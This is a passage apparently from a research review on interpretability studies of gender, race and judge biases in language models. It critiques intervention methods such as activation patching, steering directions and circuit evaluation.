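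The first causal studies of gender bias used models now mainly of historical interest. Besides the sentences about nurses described earlier, Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". A model tends to continue with "was caring" if it links "she" to the nurse, and with "was screaming" if it links "she" to the farmer. The researchers patched in attention weights from the same prompt with "he" and found that 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small reproduced the effect of patching all of them. The first six heads they selected were in layers 4 and 5.

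On the sentences about professions, 4% of the neurons reproduced the whole effect, and over half of those were in the word embeddings or the first layer. Vig and colleagues conclude that gender bias is sparse, but the neuron result supports this less strongly than it seems to. They patched activations at the profession word and counted the word's initial embedding as one of 13 layers. Copying the whole embedding of "man" over that of "nurse" is the same as changing the word, so one thirteenth of the neurons (about 8%) would reproduce the whole effect in any model of this shape.

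The neurons also seemed to reinforce one another. Their separate effects in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0, but patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. The heads' separate effects added up to within 11.3% of their joint effect in every version of GPT-2, which suggests that heads act mostly independently. Part of this contrast comes from measuring bias as a ratio. If 400 neurons each raised the ratio by 1%, their separate effects would add up to 4.0, but together they would multiply it by about 54. On the log-odds scale, these neurons would not interact. The total effect in the experiments on heads was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and sums and products hardly differ for changes that small. Vig and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so some of the reinforcement may be real.

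Retraining can change which heads are most influential. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, applied the same analysis to GPT-2 small before and after two debiasing methods, one of which trains the model on text with the genders swapped. They also trained some versions to detect toxic comments. The most influential heads were in layer 0 of the original model, in layers 1 and 5 after training on the gender-swapped text, and in layer 10 after training on toxic comments alone. However, they illustrate this with a single pair of sentences. Vig and colleagues had found the most influential heads in layers 4 and 5 of the same original model, so the choice of examples may matter as much as the retraining.

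The debiasing had mixed results. Training on gender-swapped text lowered GPT-2's score on one stereotype test from 56.9 to 55.0, where 50 means no preference for the stereotype. But on another test, which measures how closely the model associates names with careers or subjects, the bias rose from almost nothing to 0.86.

### Bias connections in GPT-2 and Llama 2

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for which connections between components carry bias about nationality and gender. They prompted GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 with sentences such as "Afghan people are so", using 224 nationalities, and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded", using 320 professions. For the contrasting prompts they used "Emirati" and "broadcaster", which had produced little bias. They scored every connection by attribution patching.

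Their figures only loosely support their conclusion that the bias is highly localised. Most of the important connections in Llama 2 were in the first twelve layers and the last two, which together make up nearly half the model. Lowering the bias measure by 90% required damaging 40% of the top connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. The measure adds up the probability of positive words (or male ones) among the model's ten most likely next words, so it would also fall if the damage only made the model's predictions less certain.

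The important connections also depended on the wording. Adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" left little overlap between the top connections for the two versions. The top connections for the two gender sentences overlapped substantially, even though one sentence was about a doctor's mistake and the other about a doctor's miracle. This is probably because both sentences end in a verb that "him" or "her" could follow, so the models use many of the same connections to produce a pronoun, whether or not the choice is biased. This could also explain why the connections for gender and nationality hardly overlapped. Training the models on Shakespeare changed the important connections too, although Chandna and colleagues say it left the bias unchanged.

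They then replaced the signals along the top 400 connections in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2 with those from the contrasting prompts. The table shows how this changed the models' bias and their scores on a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

| Sentence | GPT-2 Small: bias | Grammar | GPT-2 Large: bias | Grammar | Llama 2: bias | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
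| "Afghan people are so" | −35.9% | −22.6% | +8.9% | −3.1% | −9.2% | −2.1% |
| The same after "As expected," | −30.4% | −18.1% | −71.3% | −4.7% | −35.4% | −0.01% |
| The doctor's mistake | −21.9% | −0.7% | −2.9% | −6.4% | −28.8% | −5.7% |
| The doctor's miracle | −19.9% | −2.6% | −1.2% | −10.0% | −25.0% | −7.1% |

In GPT-2 Large, the connections for gender mattered more for grammar than for bias. The best result was for the longer nationality sentence in Llama 2, where bias fell by a third without harming grammar or the recognition of names of people and places. But the same model's bias fell by only 9% on the shorter sentence, so a good result on one wording is weak evidence for another. A comparison with random sets of connections of the same size would show how much of the damage is specific to these connections. Alam used the same control for bias heads.

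### A race subspace in small models

Choosing whom to hire is a different task from completing a sentence about doctors. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, for yes-or-no decisions on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Each profile gave a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White. They looked for prompts on which the models showed bias, so we can't infer from the size of the bias how often it occurs.

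Their measure compares the decisions for the same qualifications $q_i$ under names from the four groups:

$$\text{BiasScore} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\{D(q_i, r) : r \in \text{races}\}\big)$$

Here $D$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over the four races. The score is 0 when race never changes a decision and 50 when every applicant would get in under two of the races and not under the other two. Since a name stands for each race, the score also reflects preferences between individual names.

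Gemma scored 13.54 on admissions and 8.55 on hiring. Telling it not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised the hiring score to 20.34 and cut the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points. Nguyen and Tan then used distributed alignment search to find a subspace that carries race. They trained the subspace so that copying it from one applicant's run into another's would produce the answer the model would give if the second applicant had the first one's name. Patching at the last token of the prompt produced that answer up to 85% of the time in Gemma and 72% in Llama.

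Replacing the subspace's content with its average over all races lowered Gemma's BiasScore by 57% on admissions (to 5.75) and by 38% on hiring (to 5.31). In Llama, it lowered the admissions score by 32% but failed on hiring. The table shows how Gemma's acceptance rates changed, including in three tests of whether the subspace from the original admissions prompt works elsewhere.

| Decision | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
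|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, names only | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| After averaging | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Hiring, names only | 67.3% | 60.8% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| After averaging | 69.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 70.8% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 42.0% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 44.3% |
| After averaging | 1.3% | 5.3% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Admissions, race stated and no name | 68.0% | 57.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% |
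| After averaging | 73.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% | 68.8% |

On the original prompt, averaging within the subspace turned a 12-point lead for White applicants over Black applicants into a 5-point lead for Black applicants. It worked best on hiring, even though the subspace came from a different task. With a bulleted list, Gemma rejected nearly everyone, which lowers the BiasScore without making the model fairer. With the race stated outright, averaging within the subspace brought the groups much closer together, but averaging the model's whole activation at that layer worked about as well, so the subspace added nothing there.

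On the original prompt, averaging the whole activation lowered the BiasScore only from 13.54 to 11.94, a smaller effect than averaging just one part of it. The dispute over subspace patching concerns the same puzzle. The comparison is not quite fair, because averaging everything also removes information about qualifications, and small differences between names may then decide more cases. But the search could use 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and was optimized to change decisions, so it could have found a subspace that strongly affects the answer but isn't the model's own representation of race.

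### Race and gender directions in realistic hiring

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used a much simpler method that carried over better in larger models. The paper first showed that tests of hiring bias can understate it when they are too simple. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little besides a résumé, each of four open models chose to interview Black and White applicants at rates less than 2 percentage points apart. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and text about its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

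Asking the three commercial models to reason before they answered removed the gap. An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back, though Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this test because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap, averaged over their four anti-discrimination instructions, was 12 points. Every gap favoured Black applicants and women, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

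Realistic context may reveal an existing bias rather than create a new one. Suppose a name adds 0.4 to an applicant's log-odds of an interview. If the model would accept 98% of such applicants without the name, the name raises that rate by about 0.6 percentage points. If the context makes the model more selective and the rate falls to 50%, the same name raises it by about 10 points. Measuring the log-odds in the open models would show whether $n$, the name's effect, grows when the company's details are added. If it doesn't, the context has only moved more applicants close to the decision threshold.

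To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks took the difference between the average activations for the two racial groups on a separate set of short artificial scenarios, rescaled each coordinate by its usual variation, and did the same for gender. During the hiring task they then moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups:

$$x' = x - \sum_{k \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} (u_k \cdot x - b_k)\, u_k$$

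Here $u_k$ is the direction for race or gender, and $b_k$ is the midpoint of the two groups' average values along it. They applied this edit at every token and every layer. Setting the values along $u_k$ to zero instead had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, which is a known risk of zero ablation.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most tests and below 2.5 points in all of them. It changed the acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points in settings without bias. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

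In the most informative test, Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, or at Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges, and the edit largely removed this preference too. A college and a first name have little in common apart from their association with race, so the bias probably depends on a fairly general signal for race rather than on quirks of particular names. The experiment can't show where the model turns that signal into a preference, because editing every layer at once is much like deleting the cue from the prompt.

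These directions carried over when Nguyen and Tan's subspace often did not, possibly because the two methods intervene at different places. The activation at the last token, halfway through the model, already mixes the applicant's race with the decision and the prompt format. The average difference over all tokens is closer to the cue itself. Karvonen and Marks also used two directions instead of hundreds of dimensions, did not train them to change decisions, and worked with models of 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these matters most, but running both methods on one model with both prompt formats would be an easy way to find out.

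### Which group gains

Gemma 2B favoured White and Asian names, while the larger models favoured Black applicants. Audits from 2026 do not settle the direction either.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female Japanese names. On a scale from 1 to 10, five models rated the same résumé 0.162 points higher on average under a woman's name. The effect was largest in GPT-4o, nearly as large in Claude Sonnet 4.6, and not significant in Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to ignore gender barely helped, while removing the name eliminated nearly the whole effect. The name was therefore the route by which gender entered. (Removing names had an odd side effect: GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time.)

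*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that language models were 14.46% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. But when asked separately what salary to offer, most of the models offered women less. The largest gap was for consulting jobs, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was under 3 cents. The experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

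| Study | Models | Cue and question | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B | Names; admissions and hiring | White and Asian applicants |
| Nguyen and Tan | Gemma 2B | Stated race; admissions | Everyone but White applicants |
| Nguyen and Tan | Llama 3.2 3B | Names; hiring | Asian and Latino applicants |
| Karvonen and Marks | Seven larger models of 2024 and 2025 | Names, with realistic context; interviews | Black applicants and women |
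| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and later models | Names; callbacks | White names in GPT-3.5; later, Black names or neither |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five models of 2026 | Names; ranking with ties allowed | No clear effect |
| Hoffstedde and colleagues | Five models of 2024 to 2026 | Japanese names; ratings | Women, in four of the five |
| Gerszberg and colleagues | Models of 2023 and 2024 | Names or pronouns; hiring and salary | Women for jobs, men for pay in most models |

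Newer and larger models tend to favour women, and any racial gap they show mostly favours Black applicants. Several of these teams suspect that training meant to prevent discrimination has overcorrected, but none of these experiments tests that. The trend is not uniform. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered framing of the job advertisements when it screened résumés.

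Gemma 2B favoured White applicants when it had to infer race from a name but strongly disfavoured them when the prompt stated it. Most of the models in the salary study favoured women for the job but men for the pay. A single internal signal that made White applicants or women seem better in general could not explain either result. The model could have one signal for gender that later components use differently depending on the question, or separate routes for each question. Karvonen and Marks's edit, which moves gender to the midpoint, could help distinguish these possibilities. If it removed both the hiring gap and the pay gap in one open model, both gaps would depend on the same signal. The edit also does not require knowing in advance whom the model favours, whereas steering a model towards the group that usually loses would make the bias worse wherever the model already favours that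 group.

### Labels that tell a judge who wrote the answer

Models that grade text can also react to a note about the author. Xu and colleagues had seven judge models rate the answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, and added cues that left the facts of the answers unchanged. Three of the seven cues describe who wrote the answer or what others thought of it. The table shows how each of these three changed the average score Llama 3.1 8B gave, and its last column gives the gap between the unfavourable and favourable versions.

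| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 | −0.75 |
| Model named as the source, such as GPT-4 or GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 | −0.39 |
| Opinion of most reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 | −1.10 |

A note that the author belonged to a well-regarded group also lowered the score, so part of the 0.94-point penalty may be a reaction to any such note. The 0.75-point gap between the favourable and unfavourable notes better estimates the effect of the group itself. This effect is only loosely related to gender or race, because the paper's example of the unfavourable version is "provided by an extremist", and a reader might reasonably distrust such an author, at least on contested topics. The penalty was about 2 points on two benchmarks about social situations and between 0.5 and 0.8 on the others. Across all seven cues, the unfavourable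 versions lowered scores in every judge, from 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 to 0.94 in Qwen3 14B.

In Llama 3.1 8B, each cue shifted the last token's activation at layer 25 along roughly three to five dimensions. Xu and colleagues estimated the main direction for each cue from answers whose score had changed by at least 2 points. For three of the unfavourable cues, adding this direction while the model processed an answer without the cue lowered the score much as the cue did. Subtracting it when the cue was present brought the score back to nearly normal. They report that random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

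Xu and colleagues also steered with the direction for a different cue, which had 40% to 50% of the effect of the matching direction and about three to four times the effect of a random one. So the directions are partly specific to each cue and partly shared. The shared part could be little more than "give a lower score". They chose examples in which the score fell and mostly intervened in the middle and later layers, where the activation may already reflect the lower score as well as its cause. Steering both ways would succeed even if the directions mostly captured the lower score.

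A simple classifier that uses only the activation's position along these directions could also predict which answers would lose at least a point. Its AUC on three held-out benchmarks was 0.82, meaning it would rank a random penalised answer and a random unaffected one in the right order 82% of the time. A language model given only the text had an AUC of about 0.63. The benchmarks contained new questions but familiar kinds of cue, so this result doesn't show that the classifier would detect an unfamiliar cue.

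Xu and colleagues claim only that intervening on the directions is enough to change biased scoring. They don't claim that the judge normally relies on these directions when it produces biased scores. A researcher could test this by patching only the tokens of the note about the author and tracing how the change reaches the last token.

### Self-preference and particular names

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own writing. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies of this bias, but none of their seven cues tests for it. Their model labels test something else, since a judge can respond to the label "GPT-4" without recognising GPT-4's style, or recognise its own style without any label. To separate the effects of text and label, as with résumés and names, a study of the internals would need to give the judge its own answers and another model's, each with a true label and a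 false one. Patching at the label's tokens would trace only the label's effect. Own-style recognition is harder to trace because it could draw on every word of the answer, and any direction that separates the two models' texts might also reflect a real difference in quality.

Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku prefers particular names, such as Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris, but none of the studies in this section traces this preference. Outside researchers cannot trace it in that model without its weights, and studies that average over many names from each group cancel out preferences for individual names.

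Their methods would still apply to an open model with a similar preference. Nguyen and Tan's search is the closest fit, because they trained their subspace to reproduce the effect of another applicant's name, and the objective doesn't include race. Copying the subspace between two applicants whose names suggest the same race and gender would show whether it also carries preferences for individual names. Karvonen and Marks's edit, which moves race and gender to their midpoints, could test whether the preference depends on anything else. If the model still preferred Christopher Taylor after the edit, the preference would have to depend on another factor, such as how common the name is or which people the model associates with it.

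## Adversarial probing for cases where a preference breaks

To trace a distortion, such as a preference for one name over another, researchers first need a pair of options on which an open model clearly shows it. Adversarial probing can supply such pairs, but the term has no settled meaning, and Yin and colleagues did not define it. It can refer to searching for inputs on which a preference breaks, deliberately changing the model's internal activations, or searching for inputs on which an explanation of the model fails.

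### The pair to look for

The clearest distortion is one where the model strongly favours one option but picks the other because of its place in the list. In terms of the content term $c$ and the position term $p$, the search is for the pair with

$$\max |c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad |p| > |c|.$$

Suppose that $c = -3$ and $p = 3.5$. Without the position term $p$, the model would choose $b$ 95% of the time at temperature 1. But when $a$ comes first, the log-odds of $a$ over $b$ are 0.5, so the model picks $a$ at temperature 0. A pair with $c = -0.1$ and $p = 4$ has a larger position term, but choosing $a$ there barely goes against the model's underlying preference.

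A search for the largest $|p|$ could therefore return mostly near-ties, which can't test the view of Mazeika and colleagues that models use order effects to express indifference. Testing that view requires pairs where the model has a clear preference, such as one with $c = -3$, where it favors $b$ by odds of 20 to 1 once the position term cancels.

The search also needs a minimum margin. Each pair has two log-odds readings, one in each order, and the smaller absolute value is $|p| - |c|$ for any pair that meets the condition. A search that keeps raising $|c|$ will tend to stop where this margin is close to zero, and a trivial change in wording could then make the preference robust. Requiring a margin of 0.5, for example, avoids these borderline cases.

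A strong position bias hides much of a preference in the win rates, so ranking pairs by win rate can miss strong distortions. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models prefer text written by models, gives the example of a judge that picks the first item in 80% of cases, regardless of who wrote it, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the rest. Averaged over both orders, the model-written text wins only 58% of the time, but the true preference could be as high as 90%.

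The log-odds method gives a lower estimate for the same judge. The model-written text wins 98% of the time in first place and 18% in second, so $c$ is about 1.2 and $p$ is about 2.7. Without the position term, the text would win 77% of the time. The estimates differ because the 90% estimate treats position as sometimes replacing the judge's preference, while the log-odds method adds the two effects.

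### From a search result to a contrast pair

A search for distorted hiring choices could start with pairs of résumés and vary the names, the wording of the question, the description of the employer and the quality of the candidates. Each variation needs to present the pair in both orders. The prompts should resemble what an employer would submit, since a distortion that appears only in garbled prompts is weak evidence about hiring.

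If the model favours $b$ only because of a name, picking $a$ may be the right decision, so researchers need a separate check on the résumés' quality. They can make the weaker résumé by removing a qualification from the stronger one, or ask people to rate both without showing them the order or the model's choice.

The researcher then simplifies the prompt by deleting or neutralising one detail at a time, measuring $c$ and $p$ again, and keeping each change only if the distortion remains. If removing the employer's description makes the distortion disappear, for example, that description has to stay. The result should be a contrast pair with short résumés of equal token length, ready for activation patching.

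### Grids, model-written variations and gradients

The simplest search tests every combination in a grid. Twenty pairs of names, ten employers, five wordings and four quality levels make 4,000 combinations, or 8,000 runs if each pair is tested in both orders. A grid shows how common an effect is among the cases it covers, but it misses effects in cases the researcher did not think to include. The study of stock choices used such a grid, and the largest bias it found in the 14B model shrank when the wording changed.

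A language model can suggest factors that researchers have overlooked. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used one to look for such factors in how seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, handled hiring, loan approval and university admissions. They grouped the applications by similarity and showed the language model 30 from each task. It proposed concepts that might affect decisions, such as religion or tone, without seeing the tested models' answers. It also wrote instructions for making each concept more or less prominent in an application.

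Another model then judged whether the edited applications differed in anything besides the intended concept, and this check removed 42% of the concepts. For the remaining concepts, the researchers compared the two versions of each application, counted how often the decision changed in each direction, and corrected for the number of concepts tested. They also discarded any concept that the tested model cited in its reasoning in more than 30% of the changed decisions, because they were looking for biases that models do not mention.

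The search recovered the preferences for women and for applicants with Black-sounding names that Karvonen and Marks had found by hand, though the effects were smaller (3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12). It also found effects that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B accepted job applicants 4.0 points more often when their résumés mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't call for it. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often when the applicant seemed proficient in English and 4.4 points more often when the application was formal in tone.

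All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. But the counts of 22 and 21 overstate the evidence because the search treated different ways of signalling the same trait, such as changing a name or a pronoun, as separate concepts.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by planting biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. The search detected 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide, and always identified their direction correctly. When they repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender bias every time and an English-proficiency bias four times, so a single search can miss a real effect.

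The method tests one applicant at a time, so it can't detect position bias. Adapting it would require showing pairs in both orders and scoring them by $c$ and $p$. It would also require removing the filter for unmentioned concepts, because a preference can be distorted whether or not the model mentions the cause.

A model running the search can also use the results of earlier attempts to propose better ones. In a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a name associated with Black or White Americans. Gemma approved 27.1% of applications with Black-associated names and 27.3% of those with White-associated names. A second model then repeatedly rewrote Gemma's instructions to widen this gap, with a mild penalty for changing the approval rate for White-associated names. The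 table shows the results of four searches on 500 new pairs.

| Search | Approved, White-associated names | Approved, Black-associated names | Gap in percentage points | Instructions mention names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% | 27.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% | 21.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% | 7.8 | No |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% | 1.8 | No |

None of the instructions mentions race, and Tripathy and Buckmann take the gaps as evidence that prompts can draw out racial associations in the model. But the two largest gaps come from instructions to take the applicant's name into account, which may create a bias that ordinary mortgage prompts would not cause. Search 3 is better evidence of an existing bias, and its gap is much smaller.

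Researchers with access to a model's weights could guide the search by gradients. If $s$ is the search score and $e$ is the vector for a word in the prompt, replacing it with a word whose vector is $e'$ changes the score by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \nabla_e s \cdot (e' - e).$$

One backward pass therefore ranks many replacements. Like attribution patching, this gives a linear estimate, so the best candidates need to be checked by running the model on them. The replacements should come from a fixed list of names, employers and ordinary synonyms, because an unrestricted search can produce text that no applicant would write. This search seems to be untried for preference bias, so it isn't clear that it would do better than a good grid.

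### Changing what a probe reads

Gradients can also be used to change a model's activations without changing the prompt. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) introduced a framework called CALM to test whether a model uses the right information for a task, and applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small and now largely outdated models that fill in missing words. In one task, the model completes "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light", where "device" is correct and the relevant property is that a laser *is a kind of* device. The other 13 tasks used relations such as "part of" and "used for", which should not matter here.

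For each relation, the researchers trained a small neural network as a probe on the model's final layer. They then changed the activation $h$ to make the probe report a different value $z'$:

$$h' = h - \epsilon \,\text{sgn}\!\left(\nabla_h \mathcal{L}(g(h), z')\right)$$

Here $g$ is the probe and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error when the target is $z'$. The gradient shows which way to move each coordinate to reduce that error, and every coordinate moves by the same amount, $\epsilon = 0.1$. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would increase the error, but its text describes the step shown here.) The model then computes its answer from the altered activation.

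A competent model should change its answers when researchers alter the relevant relation and keep its answers when they alter any other. The CALM score is the average agreement with this rule over all 14 relations. BERT scored 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334, although their accuracy was almost identical at about 31%. RoBERTa scored lower on 12 of the 14 tasks. The differences in score correlated moderately with the differences in accuracy (0.51), but with only 14 tasks this could be chance ($p = 0.064$).

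Both models do well against the baseline Davies and colleagues use, which is 0.071, the score of a model whose answers change after every intervention. But a model whose answers never changed would score 0.93, because it would satisfy the rule for 13 of the 14 relations while ignoring the relevant one. BERT's score implies that altering an irrelevant relation replaced about 59% to 67% of its top answers on average. Either BERT relies heavily on irrelevant relations, or the interventions damage much more than their target.

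A study of preference distortion could alter the encoding of qualifications, place and name one at a time and report how each change affects $c$ and $p$, rather than combining these effects in one score.

### How much else the change damages

Later work measured this damage directly. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". They altered the encoded number of the subject and used separately trained probes to check the result. *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed the subject's number. *Selectivity* measures how well it preserved the number of the other noun. *Reliability* combines completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$:

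$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

The table gives results for the final layer, with each method set to the strength at which it was most reliable. The three gradient attacks differ in how they choose their steps. AlterRep uses linear probes to change the activation so that it encodes the property's other value, while INLP and RLACE try to remove the property.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
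|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack (FGSM) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Repeated gradient attack (PGD) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Combined gradient attacks (AutoAttack) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

CALM's main results used the one-step attack on the final layer, at nearly the same strength ($\epsilon$ of 0.1, against 0.112 here). The attack's low selectivity makes damage to other information a plausible reason for the low CALM scores. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that a more powerful intervention may change the target more fully but also damage other information, so researchers can't tell which change altered the model's behaviour.

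Gradient attacks were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9 of BERT, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer. The removal methods may score badly partly because the test is unsuited to them. No English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the probes used for checking were not trained on activations like the ones these methods try to create. Canby and colleagues studied one small model and one grammatical task, so the layer numbers are no guide for a model like Llama 3 8B.

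For position bias, activation patching is usually better, because swapping the two résumés produces a real activation for the other order. A gradient attack is more useful for properties that are hard to change in the prompt without changing other things. It could also test whether the model encodes position nonlinearly. If an attack on a nonlinear probe moves $p$ much more than an equally selective attack on a linear probe, the linear probe has probably missed something the model uses.

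Strong interventions can also make a tiny effect look like a large hidden bias. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference between Gemma's activations for Black-associated and White-associated names and added multiples of it to the residual stream. Adding 40 times the difference in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the 32 approvals they tested for White-associated names into denials. Subtracting the difference from the activations for denied applications with Black-associated names rarely produced approvals. They conclude that the model has a latent racial bias that works in one direction and is normally suppressed.

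A simpler explanation, in which the model suppresses nothing, also fits. Suppose adding the vector at 40 times its normal size lowers the log-odds of approval by 4. If the effect is proportional, an ordinary difference in names lowers them by only 0.1, which would barely affect approval rates. Subtracting the vector at the same size would raise the log-odds by 4, but applicants who started more than 4 below the threshold would still be rejected. Measuring changes in log-odds, as well as reversed decisions, would show whether the vector works in only one direction or the applicants started at different distances from the threshold.

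The size of the intervention is also a concern. The difference vector was about 1% as large as a typical activation, so multiplying it by 40 changes the activation by about 40%, far more than a name does. Vectors from later layers reversed every approval at only 10 times their normal size, but those vectors were longer to begin with. As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names associated with the same race, which had much less effect. These vectors were also much shorter, so at the same multiple they changed the activations less. Random vectors as long as the original difference vector would be a better comparison.

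### Inputs on which an explanation fails

A circuit can closely match the full model on average and still fail on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such failures in three published circuits. The name circuit in GPT-2 small identifies which of two people should receive an object. The year circuit, also in GPT-2 small, completes a range of years with a later one. The code circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's description.

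They kept each circuit intact, replaced the signals outside it with those from another prompt, and compared the resulting probabilities with the full model's:

$$D = \sum_y M(y) \log \frac{M(y)}{C(y)}$$

$M(y)$ and $C(y)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to token $y$. This quantity, the *KL divergence*, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers computed it for a million pairs of an input and a replacement prompt. In the table, "matched" replacements keep details such as the place and the object, as in the original studies of these circuits. "Mixed" replacements can come from any prompt for the task.

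| Circuit | Matched: average | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: largest | Mixed: average | Mixed: 99th percentile | Mixed: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Years | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Code | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |

If the full model is certain of an answer, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means a probability of about 1 in 6,800. The inputs behind the large failures look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The full model correctly answers "Stephen", while the circuit strongly favours "Jacob".

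The year circuit held up much better. Even on its ten worst inputs, its most likely answers were valid years. With mixed replacements, its worst cases arose because very few later years are possible after a year such as 1694, while the replacement prompt allowed almost any.

The failures of the other circuits are harder to interpret. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of GPT-2 outside the name circuit become active for romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace. Further tests showed high divergence for those objects. However, four of the ten worst inputs with mixed replacements involve a basketball, and the data contain only eight objects. For the code circuit, seven of the ten worst cases used the same replacement prompt, and the circuit often answered with the parameter "file" from that prompt. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what the researchers put in place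 of the missing components.

Despite the title, they found these cases by random sampling, not by a search that tries to make the disagreement worse. Random sampling does allow a statistical guarantee. Let $x_q$ be the divergence that a share $q$ of inputs stay below, and let $\hat{x}_q$ be a slightly higher percentile, $q + \epsilon$, of $n$ independent samples. The probability that $\hat{x}_q$ is high enough to serve as an upper bound is

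$$P(\hat{x}_q \ge x_q) = F\left(\lceil (q+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\, n, q\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. For example, a researcher who draws 1,049 random inputs can take the sixth-largest divergence as an upper bound for 99% of all inputs, with 95% confidence. This says nothing about the remaining 1%, which may contain the distortions of most interest.

The KL divergence also counts differences in tokens unrelated to the choice, so a study of preference distortion should again compare $c$ and $p$. Suppose a circuit reproduces $p = 1$ exactly on 95 pairs of good résumés, but also gives $p = 1$ on 5 pairs of poor ones where the full model has $p = -1.7$. The average error is only 0.135, but the largest is 2.7, and the circuit does not reproduce the switch from first to second place.

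Newer work tries to prove how a circuit behaves instead of sampling it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the circuit's output to stay within a distance $\delta$ of the full model's for every input in a continuous region around the chosen examples:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ in the region}$$

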